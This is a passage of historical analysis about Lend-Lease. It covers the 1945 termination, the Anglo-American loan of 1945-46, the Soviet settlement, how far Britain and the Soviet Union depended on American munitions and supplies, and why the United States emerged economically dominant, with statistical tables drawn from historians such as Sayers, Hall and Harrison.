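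British secrecy made the case harder to explain. The British government feared that publishing the size of its debts would frighten its creditors, and it did not trust the US government to keep the figures confidential. In November 1941 newspapers in London and New York had printed figures that the Bank of England had given the US Treasury in confidence for a committee of Congress.

In February 1944 Roosevelt asked Churchill to bring Britain's reserves down to about $1 billion. Churchill refused, and they reached $1.6 billion by the middle of the year, mainly because American soldiers were spending their pay in Britain and other sterling countries. The limit only slowed the growth of the reserves. The $1.6 billion was worth about £400 million, or 13 per cent of what Britain owed abroad at the end of the year.

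The Soviet Union faced no such limit, although it had no comparable debts and the US Treasury believed that its reserves were twice Britain's. American officials told a frustrated British colleague that the Russians would simply refuse to answer if questioned. Sayers nevertheless thinks that Britain was right to cooperate. It needed the joint boards that allocated supplies, and American support helped to maintain confidence in sterling.

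### Plans for the war against Japan

British planners expected the war against Japan to last about 18 months after Germany's defeat. They hoped to use that time to start repairing bombed houses and rebuilding the export trade while American supplies kept arriving.

At Quebec in September 1944, Roosevelt agreed to let Britain return some factories to civilian work while still receiving Lend-Lease. Until then, the United States had supplied only what Britain could not provide even by stretching its own resources to the limit. Keynes then spent two months in Washington working out the details, and the Americans agreed to supply $2.8 billion of munitions and $2.6 billion of other goods for the first year after Germany's defeat.

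Keynes decided not to press for a formal document. He thought the Americans' word at least as good as their bond, and expected any text to contain loopholes. But Roosevelt died in April 1945, and Harry Truman had taken little part in these arrangements. When a British official raised the agreement with Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau after Germany's surrender, Morgenthau said he was "quite rusty" on the subject. He had already written that the programmes were for American budgeting and did not technically bind the government.

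When Congress renewed the Lend-Lease Act in March 1945, it barred the use of Lend-Lease money for postwar relief, rehabilitation and reconstruction. Leo Crowley, who ran the programme, assured Congress that aid would end with the war.

### The Soviet cut-off of May 1945

The Soviet Union felt the change first. Germany surrendered on 8 May, and three days later Truman approved an order to cut Soviet aid. On 12 May officials not only stopped loading cargoes for European Russia but told ships already at sea to turn back. (Sayers dates the stoppage two days later.)

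Soviet officials protested, and the American government withdrew the order to the ships within about a day. It let cargoes already on the way continue, and it kept supplying the Soviet Far East because Stalin had promised to enter the war against Japan, but it did not restore the full programme. When Harry Hopkins visited Moscow at the end of May, Stalin accepted that the United States could end the aid but called the way it had done so "unfortunate and even brutal".

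American officials had a legal reason to stop most of the shipments, since Lend-Lease was for the defence of the United States and the war in Europe was over, but the law did not require them to recall ships at sea. The Treasury in London noticed, but it expected better treatment because it had always answered American questions.

### The end of Lend-Lease

On 5 July Truman limited military Lend-Lease to the war against Japan, though food shipments to Britain continued. That war ended more than a year sooner than British planners had assumed. Japan announced its surrender on 15 August, and two days later the Americans decided at a White House meeting to stop the programme. British officials in Washington first learned of the decision from a Sunday newspaper on 19 August. That day the Americans stopped loading food for Britain, and the British could not find a senior official to ask about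 it. The formal letter came on 20 August.

Under the terms of the August 1945 cut-off, the United States would sign no new Lend-Lease contracts. Britain would have to pay for goods still in factories or awaiting shipment, and would have to inventory and pay for the usable stocks it already held. For 60 days, it could order supplies through American agencies if it paid cash.

Sayers concludes that the law and the promises to Congress left Truman no other course. Congress had ruled out using Lend-Lease for reconstruction. But the law allowed the government to supply goods on credit if they were already on order, and nothing in it prevented Truman from consulting the British or giving them notice. Morgenthau, who had left office in July, later wrote that the government had "brutally" cut off its allies.

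Food was the most urgent problem. Even if ships already at sea delivered their cargoes, a pause in buying would leave a gap in arrivals that autumn. Britain therefore agreed to pay cash for new supplies, but told its officials to buy only essentials they could not find elsewhere.

On 24 August Attlee, now Prime Minister, explained the position to the Commons. Britain was spending abroad at a rate of £2 billion a year, not counting munitions it no longer needed. Exports brought in £350 million, and other income, most of it temporary, came to £450 million. This left a gap of £1.2 billion, or about $4.8 billion a year.

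Some goods were still in the pipeline, meaning that the Americans had ordered them for Britain but not yet handed them over. The Americans offered to sell these goods on credit over 30 years at 2⅜ per cent. Britain wanted better terms, and on 6 September Truman confirmed that the goods could keep moving while the two governments negotiated.

Under the terms in the UK Government's *Joint Memorandum and Agreements* (1946), free aid generally ended on 2 September 1945, when Japan signed the surrender. Each country would pay the other for later deliveries at cost, and only the balance would count as debt. Britain could refuse goods but had to cover the cost of cancelling them. The negotiators estimated the balance at $118 million, and Sayers gives the figures behind this estimate. American goods in the pipeline were worth $296 million and British goods going the other way $125 million, a difference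 of $171 million. The United States owed Britain $53 million for various wartime claims, which was subtracted from that difference.

### Keynes asks for justice

Keynes had been thinking about postwar finance since the spring. In papers for the Cabinet, he compared three courses, which he called Starvation Corner, Temptation and Justice.

Keynes used the name "Starvation Corner" for what would happen if Britain did nothing about its debts. Britain would have to keep strict rationing and direct its foreign trade "somewhat on the Russian model". He thought other countries would retaliate, and that the sterling area depended on a currency its members could freely exchange.

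The Temptation option was an American loan of $5 billion to $8 billion on American terms. Britain would use some of the dollars to pay its sterling creditors, replacing sterling debt with dollar debt. Keynes calculated that this would leave Britain owing $20 billion or more, at least as much as the Allies were likely to demand from Germany. He called that an "outrageous crown and conclusion" to the war.

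Under the plan Keynes called Justice, the Allies would reconsider how they had shared the cost of the war. The United States would refund about $3 billion that Britain had spent there before Lend-Lease took effect, and the sterling creditors would cancel part of what Britain owed them. Keynes had a reasonable case, since Britain had paid cash while fighting Germany without the United States. But Congress would have had to pay again for a war that Americans thought they had already financed generously.

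Keynes went to Washington in September hoping for a gift, or at least an interest-free loan. The American negotiators, led by the new Treasury Secretary, Fred Vinson, and Will Clayton of the State Department, told him that Congress would approve neither. They were more interested in Britain's future trade and currency policies than in what it had sacrificed. Vinson proposed a loan of $3.5 billion and Clayton $4 billion, and Truman chose the midpoint, $3.75 billion.

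### The terms of the loan

The two governments announced their agreement on 6 December 1945. It combined a new loan with the settlement for Lend-Lease:

| Part of the debt | Amount ($ million) |
|---|---|
| New credit | 3,750 |
| Lend-Lease stocks in Britain and surplus American property | 532 |
| Pipeline goods, after deducting British goods and claims | 118 |
| **Total** | **4,400** |

Britain did not have to pay for anything it had used up during the war. The $650 million for leftover goods and the pipeline came to about 2 cents for each dollar of Lend-Lease aid to the British Empire.

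The loan carried 2 per cent interest, and Britain would repay it in 50 annual instalments starting at the end of 1951. On the full $3.75 billion, this meant about $119 million a year. No interest accrued before 1951, so the effective rate on money borrowed at the end of 1946 was about 1.7 per cent. The American government was paying more than 2 per cent on its own long-term bonds.

The British government later put the final amounts at $3,750 million for the credit and $586 million for Lend-Lease, somewhat less than the first estimate. Together they make $4,336 million, or about £1,075 million at the exchange rate of $4.03 to the pound. The Lend-Lease part was about £145 million, but popular accounts often give the whole debt as the price of the leftover Lend-Lease goods.

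The conditions caused more trouble than the interest. Within a year of the loan taking effect, Britain had to let foreigners exchange the pounds they earned from current trade for dollars. It also had to stop using import quotas to discriminate against American goods and join the new International Monetary Fund, which would oversee exchange rates. Britain promised to negotiate with its creditors over the sterling balances, but the agreement did not cancel any of them.

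The Commons approved the agreement by 345 votes to 98, with most Conservatives abstaining. During the debate, Churchill revealed Roosevelt's private assurance of 1942 about imperial preference. Congress did not approve the loan until July 1946. Many members disliked lending to a Labour government that was nationalising industry, but growing fear of the Soviet Union helped the loan pass. Canada, with a much smaller economy, lent Britain another 1.25 billion Canadian dollars on similar terms.

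### Five weeks of convertibility

The year's grace ended on 15 July 1947. Until then, an Argentine firm that sold Britain £1 million of beef might have had to spend the money on British goods or leave it in London. Now it could ask for $4.03 million instead, and firms in many countries asked for dollars because dollars were scarce worldwide. The loan was meant to cover Britain's own deficit with the United States, but Britain was now using it to cover other countries' deficits too.

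On 20 August the government suspended convertibility after five weeks. About $400 million of the $3.75 billion remained, although Congress had made the credit available until the end of 1951.

Convertibility was one of several causes. The loan had been running down quickly for months. A fuel crisis during the severe winter of 1947 had closed factories and cut exports, and American wholesale prices had risen by more than a third since the end of 1945, so each borrowed dollar bought at least a quarter less. But the deadline let foreigners turn sterling into dollars before British exports had recovered enough to support convertibility. Keynes, who died in April 1946, had accepted the deadline reluctantly.

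In 1949 Britain devalued the pound to $2.80. Because the debt was in dollars, each payment now cost 44 per cent more in sterling. Later inflation made the payments much easier. Britain postponed six of them, so it made the last, of about $83 million, on 29 December 2006 instead of in 2000.

### The Soviet settlement

The Soviet Union also bought its pipeline goods on credit, under an agreement of October 1945. It would not agree on a price for the other American goods it still had. The United States asked for payment only for those useful in peacetime, and in 1948 it proposed $1.3 billion. The Soviet government offered $170 million. By 1951 the United States had come down to $800 million and the Soviet Union had gone up to $300 million, but they did not settle for another two decades.

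In October 1972, as relations improved, the Soviet Union agreed to pay $722 million by 2001. This was nearly 7 per cent of the $11 billion of wartime aid, compared with Britain's 2 per cent. But American prices had more than doubled since 1945, so in wartime dollars the sum was closer to 3 per cent.

The Soviet Union had to pay only $48 million unconditionally. It would pay the rest only if the United States charged Soviet goods the same tariffs as those of most other countries. In 1974 Congress made those tariffs conditional on freer emigration, and the Soviet government rejected the trade agreement. It had paid the $48 million, which left $674 million outstanding. Russia took over the debt after 1991 and paid it off in 2006, the same year as Britain.

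### How much the leverage achieved

Imperial preference survived American pressure. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade of 1947, Britain and the Dominions reduced some of their preferences and promised not to widen the rest, and the United States lowered many of its own tariffs. The American negotiators had pressed for much larger cuts in the preferences but accepted less, partly because they did not want the talks to collapse while Britain was in a dollar crisis. Britain gave up the remaining preferences only after it joined the European Economic Community in 1973.

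The export restrictions did not have the lasting effect that British traders had feared. By 1950 Britain was exporting over 50 percent more than before the war. The limit on reserves may have done more damage, because it left Britain with less to fall back on when Lend-Lease ended and weakened its position in negotiating the loan.

Historians disagree about whether the terms were generous or coercive. Robert Skidelsky, Keynes's biographer, describes Keynes as fighting to preserve Britain as a great power against the United States. The reserve limit, the convertibility deadline and the American habit of announcing decisions without consultation support that view. Sayers records much British resentment of these methods, but he set out to describe events as officials in London saw them, so his account gives more space to their grievances than to the pressures on Roosevelt. On price alone, the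 terms were generous, because the United States charged nothing for most of the $31.4 billion in aid and lent at less than its own cost of borrowing.

American negotiators got the quickest results when they set a deadline. Article VII set no deadline, and Britain was still defending imperial preference five years after signing it. The loan agreement required Britain to make sterling convertible by July 1947, and Britain did so on the day, although its reserves were too small to sustain convertibility. When Britain suspended it, the American government accepted the decision, and sterling did not become convertible again for most foreign holders until the end of 1958.

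## How far Britain and the Soviet Union depended on American production

American factories made about a fifth of the munitions that the British Commonwealth used in the war. Allied aid, most of it American, added about 5 per cent to Soviet national output in 1942 and about 10 per cent in each of the next two years. Both countries therefore fought mainly with what they produced themselves. Historians disagree most about how long each country would have needed to replace the imports and what it would have had to give up to do so, and these shares do not show either.

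### Where British munitions came from

R.G.D. Allen, the statistician of the British Supply Council in Washington, published an estimate in 1946 of where the Commonwealth got its munitions. Hall reprints the results, as percentages of the total for each period:

| Period | Britain | Canada | US, for cash | US, Lend-Lease | US total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1939 – December 1940 | 90.7 | 2.6 | 5.6 | – | 5.6 |
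| 1941 | 81.8 | 5.2 | 9.1 | 2.4 | 11.5 |
| 1942 | 72.6 | 8.6 | 4.7 | 12.2 | 16.9 |
| 1943 | 62.4 | 8.8 | 2.4 | 24.5 | 26.9 |
| 1944 | 61.2 | 8.9 | 1.5 | 27.2 | 28.7 |
| January – June 1945 | 66.1 | 10.0 | 1.2 | 21.0 | 22.2 |
| Whole war | 69.5 | 7.9 | 3.7 | 17.3 | 21.0 |

Australia, New Zealand, India and South Africa provided most of the remainder, which never reached 2 per cent. Hall puts the American share at 17 per cent in his preface, which matches Lend-Lease alone and leaves out the weapons Britain bought for cash.

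Canada supplied more than a third as much as the United States, with less than a tenth of the population. Canadian factories built about 800,000 motor and armoured vehicles. The table understates Canada's contribution because it leaves out food and raw materials.

The shares also depend on the exchange rate Allen used. He counted £1 of British munitions as $7 because the same munitions cost more to make in America. The official rate of about $4 to the pound would make British output look much smaller and raise the American share from 21 to about 30 per cent, but Allen's rate is the better guide to the quantity of weapons.

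### Tanks, trucks and radio valves

Britain relied on America much more for some items than for others, partly by agreement. In late 1942 the two governments drew up a list of 31 types of equipment and the amounts Britain was to receive. Britain would get nearly all its self-propelled guns, tank transporters and ten-ton trucks from American factories, and many of its tanks, landing craft and light bombers. Hall points out that once Britain had planned its forces around a fixed American contribution, a late or short delivery could leave whole units without part of their equipment.

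Heavy trucks remained scarce until the end of the war. In 1944 Britain needed 35,737 heavy trucks and tractors but could get only 65 per cent of them, and more than two-thirds of those it got came from the United States. That year American factories also sent Britain 17.4 million radio valves, the electronic components used in radios and radar. British officials had forecast a need for more than 50 million valves in 1943 and even more in 1944, so the American valves met at most about a third of the forecast need for 1944.

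A shortfall in Sherman tank deliveries tested whether Britain could replace American tanks. At the end of 1943 American officials suggested that Britain make fewer tanks and rely more on Shermans. They considered British models inferior and a waste of machine tools and metal, but Britain kept its tank factories running.

American plans for 1944 allotted Britain nearly 9,000 Shermans, two-thirds of the medium tanks it expected that year. Only 60 per cent arrived. American tank reserves in Europe had run dangerously low, and from October Britain gave up all the Shermans it would normally have received, along with some already in the field. In all, Britain went without nearly 5,000 Shermans. Some armoured units that had converted to American tanks had to convert back to British ones, which they could do only because British factories were still making them.

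### How imports freed British workers

When Britain imported a truck or a ton of wheat, the people who would have produced it could join the army or build bombers instead. According to Hall, Britain put a larger share of its people into the forces and war industry than any other country at war, and American food and raw materials helped make this possible. Importing these goods from the United States also saved shipping space, because Canada was the only other country that could supply them with so little shipping.

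American deliveries made it easier for Britain to manage with less army equipment from its own factories. Between 1943 and 1944 the Ministry of Supply's output of army equipment fell by 14 per cent, while aircraft output rose by 7 per cent. The ministry had been losing workers to the forces, aircraft factories and shipyards. Some of the fall would probably have come anyway, since the army had already received much of its initial equipment.

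British factories would have had to raise their munitions output by 14 per cent in 1941, and by 47 per cent in 1944, to replace everything the Commonwealth received from American arms factories. Britain had hardly any workers to spare in 1944, and could have found some of the extra workers it needed only by shrinking its armed forces or lowering civilian living standards further.

### Was Britain rich or needy?

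In *Britain's War Machine* (2011), the historian David Edgerton describes Britain as a rich industrial power with a large arms industry, a huge merchant fleet and suppliers all over the world, rather than a weak island rescued by outsiders. In his view, Britain imported so much because it could afford to, and because its own people had more useful work to do.

Several of Hall's figures support Edgerton. Between 1935 and 1944 Britain produced about $43 billion of combat munitions and the United States about $107 billion, but Britain, with a third of the population, produced more per person. (The comparison includes years before the United States rearmed and leaves out trucks and merchant ships, which America built in far greater numbers.) Allen also calculated that each country gave between 4 and 5 per cent of its national income in aid to the other.

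Hall nevertheless writes that Britain relied on finished weapons from overseas more than in any earlier war. He adds that no overall percentage could measure the value of the machine tools it bought in 1939 and 1940 or the merchant ships it received later.

Edgerton's account fits 1940 better than 1944. In 1940 Britain chose what to buy and paid for it. From 1941 it needed Lend-Lease to keep importing from America on that scale. By 1944 it had arranged its workforce around American supplies and could not have reversed this quickly.

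### The Soviet claim of 4 per cent

Nikolai Voznesensky, the head of Soviet wartime planning, wrote in a book published at the end of 1947 that Allied deliveries came to only about 4 per cent of Soviet production. According to Harrison's 1993 paper, which goes back to the exact wording, Voznesensky was comparing deliveries of industrial goods with the output of Soviet state industry, and he did not make clear whether he meant 1942 and 1943 or the whole war. Later Soviet and Western writers often turned this into a claim that all Allied aid equalled 4 per cent of everything the Soviet economy produced.

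In 1948 the American economist Alexander Gerschenkron faulted the figure because deliveries had not yet peaked in 1942 and 1943, and because the official exchange rate overvalued the ruble, which made imports look small. At that rate a dollar was worth 5.3 rubles, but Harrison calculated that a dollar's worth of military goods would have cost 8.4 rubles at prewar Soviet prices.

Soviet statistics also counted some production twice. If a mill sells 100 rubles of steel to a factory that turns it into a 300-ruble tank, adding their outputs gives 400 rubles, although the army receives only a 300-ruble tank. This makes domestic output look larger and imports look smaller by comparison.

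Harrison (2024), in *Economic warfare and the battlefield on the Eastern front, 1941-1945*, avoids these problems by measuring both imports and gross domestic product (GDP) at prewar Soviet costs. His figures, in billions of rubles, give these results:

| Year | GDP | Net imports | Imports as a share of GDP | Defence spending | Civilian spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 253.9 | 0.0 | 0% | 43.9 | 210.0 |
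| 1941 | 218.7 | 0.3 | 0.1% | 61.8 | 157.2 |
| 1942 | 166.7 | 7.8 | 4.7% | 101.4 | 73.1 |
| 1943 | 185.4 | 19.0 | 10.2% | 113.2 | 91.2 |
| 1944 | 220.3 | 22.9 | 10.4% | 117.2 | 126.0 |

The imports include British aid. Harrison's 1993 paper had put them higher, at 11 per cent of GDP in 1942, 16 per cent in 1943 and 14 per cent in 1944, so the estimates remain uncertain. But even the lower estimates for 1943 and 1944 are more than double Voznesensky's 4 per cent.

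When the Soviet Union received an American truck, it could put the workers and steel it saved to other uses, so even aid in the form of weapons did not all go to strengthening the front. Harrison estimated in 1993 that about half the value of the aid went into extra defence spending. Between 1942 and 1943–44, the resources available to the Soviet government grew by a total of 78.6 billion rubles, of which it spent 38.3 billion, or 49 per cent, on defence. He assumed that without aid the government would have divided its cuts in the same proportion.

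The other half kept civilians fed and factories in repair, which was essential because people were already starving. Harrison warns that the calculation is crude. It assumes that Soviet output would have stayed the same without aid, although hungrier workers and a weaker army would probably have reduced it.

### Shortages that money could not measure

Many historians think such totals are a poor measure of Soviet dependence on Lend-Lease. The Russian historian Boris Sokolov argues that without Western supplies the Soviet Union could not have resisted the invasion, let alone won, because it could not make enough weapons, fuel and ammunition by itself. Albert Weeks reached a similar conclusion in *Russia's Life-Saver* (2004). The National WWII Museum also credits Lend-Lease with having "enabled the victory on the Russian Front".

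Some of the best evidence for this argument comes from Voznesensky himself. In 1946, the year before his book appeared, he reported to the Soviet government on goods that would be scarce now that Lend-Lease had ended. Harrison found the report in the Soviet archives. In 1944 American deliveries had equalled 81 per cent of Soviet output of molybdenum concentrate and 52 per cent of tungsten concentrate, both used to harden steel. They had equalled 58 per cent of the output of animal fats, 50 per cent of paper and 40 per cent of lead, but only 8 per cent of rolled steel.

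The importance of Lend-Lease food depends on how it is measured. David Suadicani, also using Soviet archives, estimates that it made up less than 1 per cent of all the food available in the Soviet Union. But the imports were rich in meat and fat, and the tinned food was easy for soldiers to carry, so losing the imports would have hurt the army far more than losing an equal weight of potatoes.

*Lend-Lease*, a blog post that quotes Richard Overy, says that the programme supplied 58 per cent of Soviet aviation fuel and 53 per cent of explosives. These often-quoted figures may express deliveries as a percentage of Soviet production instead of total supply. If so, imports made up 37 per cent of the total supply of aviation fuel and 35 per cent of that of explosives.

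Harrison mainly objects that these arguments treat each import as irreplaceable. Without American radios, trucks and rations, he writes, the Soviet army would have relied more on horses, despatch riders, dried fish and stale bread. It would still have fought, but less well, and it would have moved more slowly. Likewise, factories short of molybdenum could keep making steel, but of lower quality.

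Extra supplies of one item could also be useless without other items. Some imported machinery rusted beside railway lines because the Soviet Union had no buildings or workers for it. American trucks were so effective partly because fuel, radios and packaged food arrived with them.

### The locomotives

According to one widely repeated figure, Lend-Lease provided 92.7 per cent of the railway equipment that the Soviet Union obtained during the war. Overy compares about 1,900 imported locomotives with 92 built in the Soviet Union. A reader might conclude from these figures that Soviet railways would have stopped without American help.

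But the Soviet Union already had at least 20,000 locomotives when Germany invaded, and it lost about 15 per cent of them. That left some 17,000. The American share depends on what one compares the 1,977 Lend-Lease locomotives with:

| Compared with | Soviet locomotives | American share |
|---|---|---|
| New locomotives, 1942–45 | 92 | 96% |
| New locomotives, whole war | 446 | 82% |
| Surviving prewar fleet and all new locomotives | About 17,450 | 10% |

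One estimate of the prewar fleet is 24,200, which would lower the last figure to about 9 per cent. The American share of freight wagons was even smaller. About 11,200 arrived, compared with a prewar stock of at least 500,000.

The Soviet Union built so few locomotives partly because it already had enough. It had lost about 40 per cent of its rail network but only 15 per cent of its locomotives, so it had roughly 40 per cent more locomotives per mile of track than before. It had also cut passenger traffic, so its locomotive works could make weapons instead.

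American locomotives were more useful later. They arrived from mid-1943, when the Soviet army was advancing and had to run trains over recaptured lines. Without them, the Soviet government could have put some factories back to building locomotives, but those factories would then have made fewer tanks or other weapons. The loss would have been real, but much smaller than the figure of 92.7 per cent suggests.

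Rails may have mattered more than locomotives, because German troops destroyed track as they retreated and spare locomotives could not run without it. Weapons and Warfare reports that the United States supplied 56.6 per cent of the rails the Soviet Union used during the war.

### How much arrived before Stalingrad

By the end of September 1942, the United States had shipped less than 10 per cent, by value, of the Lend-Lease aid it would eventually send to the Soviet Union, and by the end of December it had shipped 15 per cent, according to the incomplete records that Harrison reproduces. The Soviet army began its counter-offensive at Stalingrad on 19 November, and goods that left American ports in October could seldom have reached the front by then.

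The trucks prominent in accounts of Lend-Lease also came later. Imports made up only 5 per cent of Soviet military vehicles at the time of Stalingrad, according to Weapons and Warfare, although this figure comes from a repost with no named author. By 1945 nearly a third of the army's trucks were American.

British aid to the Soviet Union came earlier than American aid, and Britain had provided 60 per cent of its total by the end of June 1943. The historian Alexander Hill estimates that imported tanks, nearly all of them British, made up 30 to 40 per cent of the medium and heavy tanks defending Moscow in early December 1941. British tanks sent by the end of that year equalled only 6.5 per cent of total Soviet tank production, but over a quarter of Soviet production of medium and heavy tanks. The second comparison is more useful because light tanks were a poor substitute in battle.

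Early deliveries could therefore matter out of proportion to their tonnage. In an interview with Arctic.ru (*Mikhail Suprun*, 2016), the Russian historian Mikhail Suprun calls the supplies of 1941 and 1942 the most critical. A tank delivered when the Soviet Union had few was more useful than one delivered in 1944, when Soviet factories were producing them in large numbers.

Soviet aircraft imports were large even compared with losses. Tank Archives' *Lend Lease Statistics* (2014) compares three years of losses with imports up to July 1944. Imports equalled about 44 per cent of the aircraft lost, but only 17 per cent of the tanks and about 15 per cent of the artillery. These figures combine all imports up to mid-1944, so they cannot show how much help the Soviet Union received in its worst months.

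### Survival, speed and lives

The Soviet Union survived 1941 almost entirely without American production. Its net imports from all countries that year were about 0.1 per cent of GDP. The German attack on Moscow failed before American supplies could make much difference, though British tanks may have helped the defenders.

Historians disagree more about 1942. Harrison (2008), in *Industry and the Economy*, judges that the Soviet war effort, as it stood in the middle of the war, could not have continued for more than a few months. The government was spending more than 60 per cent of GDP on the war, and the country was not replacing its worn-out machinery. On an average day, about 9,000 soldiers died and probably at least 2,000 civilians died early.

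Without the 7.8 billion rubles of imports that year, the government would have had to cut defence spending by 8 per cent, cut civilian spending by 11 per cent, or make smaller cuts to both. Harrison's 2024 paper concludes that the war in the east would most likely have ended in 1943, which in context means a Soviet defeat. In 1993 he had thought a stalemate possible.

His figures show that the Soviet Union had little to spare, but they don't establish how much more it could have lost before it collapsed. Its people had already endured more hardship than planners would have thought possible. His case is also somewhat weaker because part of the 1942 aid came too late to affect the fighting that autumn.

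In *When Titans Clashed* (1995), David Glantz and Jonathan House think the Soviet Union would have won without Lend-Lease but might have needed another 12 to 18 months. They argue that its offensives would have run out of supplies sooner, allowing more German troops to escape. Denis Havlat, writing in 2017, doubts that the Soviet Union could have survived without Western help, but he counts military operations as well as supplies as part of that help.

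Removing Lend-Lease is a smaller change than removing the United States from the war. Harrison notes that from 1942 Germany kept more fighters in the west and over its own territory than on the eastern front, largely because of British and American bombing. Even without American trucks, the Soviet Union would still have benefited from having fewer German fighters in the east.

The evidence is strongest that American aid hastened victory. Most of the aid arrived after Stalingrad, and much of it helped the Soviet army move and stay supplied as it advanced. Stalin seems to have thought the Soviet Union could not have continued the war without it. Nikita Khrushchev recalled in the 1960s that Stalin had said so several times, but he was relying on memories some twenty years old, and Stalin himself could not know what would have happened without the aid.

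Britain does not seem to have needed American weapons to avoid defeat in 1940, when they made up less than 6 per cent of Commonwealth supplies. Imported fuel and food were harder to do without. From 1941 Britain could probably have kept defending itself without Lend-Lease, but with smaller forces and less food, and with more of its people working on exports to pay for imports.

A longer war would have killed many more people, though nobody can say how many. If the eastern war had lasted another year, with Soviet soldiers dying at only half the daily rate of 1942, over 1.6 million more of them would have died. Germany would also have kept killing civilians and prisoners wherever it held territory.

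American supplies also saved American lives. Truman said openly that every Russian, British or Australian soldier who went into battle with American equipment reduced the danger to young Americans. According to Harrison's 1993 figures, the war killed about 15 per cent of the prewar Soviet population, compared with 0.7 per cent in Britain and 0.2 per cent in the United States.

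## Why the United States came out of the war dominant

The United States ended the war with by far the largest economy. One explanation is that it owned the factories, while its allies received only their output. If so, a country that has its weapons built abroad could win a war and still lose power to its supplier.

### Three economies before and after the war

| Measure | Date | United States | Britain | Soviet Union |
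|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP ($ billion, 1990 prices) | 1938 | 800 | 284 | 359 |
| | 1944 | 1,499 | 346 | About 362 |
| GDP per head ($, 1990 prices) | 1938 | 6,134 | 5,983 | 2,150 |
| | 1950 | 9,573 | 6,847 | 2,834 |
| Share of world manufacturing | 1938 | 31% | 11% | 9% |
| | 1953 | 45% | 8% | 11% |
| Gold reserves ($ billion; Britain's include dollars) | 1938–39 | 14.5 | 2.0 | Secret |
| | End of 1945 | 20.1 | 2.5 | Secret |
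| Merchant fleet (million gross register tons) | 1939 | 11 | 18 | 1 |
| | 1948 | 29 | 18 | 2 |
| Exports ($ billion, current prices) | 1938 | 3.1 | 2.3 | Very small |
| | 1948 | 12.7 | 6.4 | Very small |

The GDP figures come from Harrison, in *The economics of World War II*, except for Soviet GDP in 1944. His table in that book puts it at 495, or 19 per cent above the 1940 level, while his later estimates in rubles put it 13 per cent below that level. The figure of 362 follows the ruble estimates. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated the manufacturing shares. The figures for ships, exports and American gold are rounded from the usual published series.

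American output nearly doubled between 1938 and 1944, while British output rose by 22 per cent and Soviet output in 1944 was about the same as in 1938. The American economy was 2.8 times the size of Britain's in 1938 and 4.3 times by 1944.

Britain's reserves look stronger than they were. On Sayers's figures, they covered more than nine-tenths of what Britain owed abroad in the summer of 1939, but only a sixth by the end of 1945. (The 1945 figure uses a slightly broader count of debts, but the two counts differ by only 9 per cent at the end of 1941, when both exist.) The export values also make Britain look stronger than it was, because prices had roughly doubled by 1948. By volume, British exports in 1945 were only 46 per cent of the 1938 level.

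### The case for factory ownership

The argument has four steps:

1. Allied orders led American firms to build new factories.
2. The factories were still in the United States when the war ended.
3. Britain used up its foreign investments and gave up most of its exports in order to fight.
4. When Britain needed help in 1945, the United States could set the terms.

"Ownership" in this argument has to mean having the factories on one's own territory, because legal title gave Britain little control over their output. Britain owned some of the machinery in the Packard plant and had paid cash for hundreds of the aircraft that the Americans kept after Pearl Harbor. In both cases the American government could decide where the output went because the factories were under its jurisdiction.

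### Allied orders and American growth

Most of the wartime demand for American goods came from the American government's own forces. Macmillan's textbook caption *Real Gross Domestic Product of the Great Powers, 1938–1945* credits American growth to Allied demand for food, weapons and ships, and to the distance of the fighting, but Lend-Lease was only about 17 per cent of American war spending. In 1944 that spending took 45 per cent of national output, so Lend-Lease took a little under 8 per cent, equal to about a sixth of the growth in output since 1938. If the United States had produced none of it, and nothing in its place, its economy would still have been four times the size of Britain's.

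Foreign orders mattered more at the start than later. In 1940 the American government spent only 2 per cent of national output on its forces, and British cash gave American industry a head start by helping to pay for arms plants that the government was not yet ready to order for itself. But military spending reached 11 per cent of output in 1941 and 43 per cent in 1943, and by then the American government was paying for most of the expansion. *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization* describes an ambitious government programme to build and equip plants. By 1944 more than half the workers in manufacturing, mining and construction were on military contracts.

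The United States could also expand quickly because so much of its economy had been idle. About one worker in seven was unemployed in 1940, and Harrison notes that the country had much more unused capacity in 1938 than the other great powers. American GDP grew by 37 per cent between 1938 and 1941, mostly before the country entered the war, and by another 37 per cent between 1941 and 1944. *From Plowshares to Swords* (Rockoff, 1995) finds that idle workers and plant were important to this growth while the country was preparing for war but relatively unimportant once it was fighting.

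The American economic lead also long predated the Allied orders. In 1938 the United States already produced more than Britain, its dominions and its colonies, which had a combined GDP of $683 billion, but it had not turned much of this output into military power. Its armed forces grew from 1.6 million people in 1941 to 11.4 million in 1945, when they were more than twice the size of Britain's.

### What the war plants were worth in peacetime

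New wartime factories would have added to American power after 1945 only if they were still useful, and Field (2022) argues in *The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization for the Second World War* that most of them added little. He attributes American dominance in 1948 more to what the economy could already produce in 1941 than to the experience of making war goods. In a passage reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023), he remarks that it was easy to connect the country's postwar strength with its success in producing hundreds of thousands of aircraft.

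Field (2018), in *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output*, calculates that total factor productivity in American manufacturing fell between 1941 and 1948. Total factor productivity measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. If a factory uses 10 per cent more workers and machines but makes only 5 per cent more goods, its productivity has fallen by about 4.5 per cent.

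Factories had to switch suddenly to products they had never made, and they often hoarded materials or stood idle waiting for them. Workers got much faster at building Liberty ships and bombers. But Field explains, in a reply to reviewers that has the same title as his book, that most of this learning applied only to the specific product being made, and the United States had stopped making most of those products by the end of the war. The war also interrupted basic research and the development of civilian goods. In *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, Rockoff calls the book persuasive, although he and other economists had grown up with stories of a production miracle.

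However, a country can become stronger by having more factories even if each is less efficient, and Field's findings on productivity do not rule this out. A better reason to doubt the importance of the new plant is that other countries gained it too. According to Harrison, all six of the great powers he studied, and France, ended the war with more machine tools than they had before it. Germany, Italy and Japan were defeated and occupied even though their stock of industrial buildings and equipment was no smaller than before the war.

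The United States stood apart because it had lost so little. The war destroyed about 25 per cent of Soviet physical wealth and 5 per cent of Britain's, but almost none of America's. Some of the American lead therefore came from other countries' wartime losses, and that lead shrank as they recovered. German GDP per head rose from 45 per cent of the American level in 1950 to 79 per cent in 1973.

Merchant ships are one of two wartime products that support the ownership claim much better than aircraft do. The United States lent Britain many ships but kept title to them. By 1948 the American fleet was more than two and a half times its prewar size, while Britain's had only returned to its prewar size.

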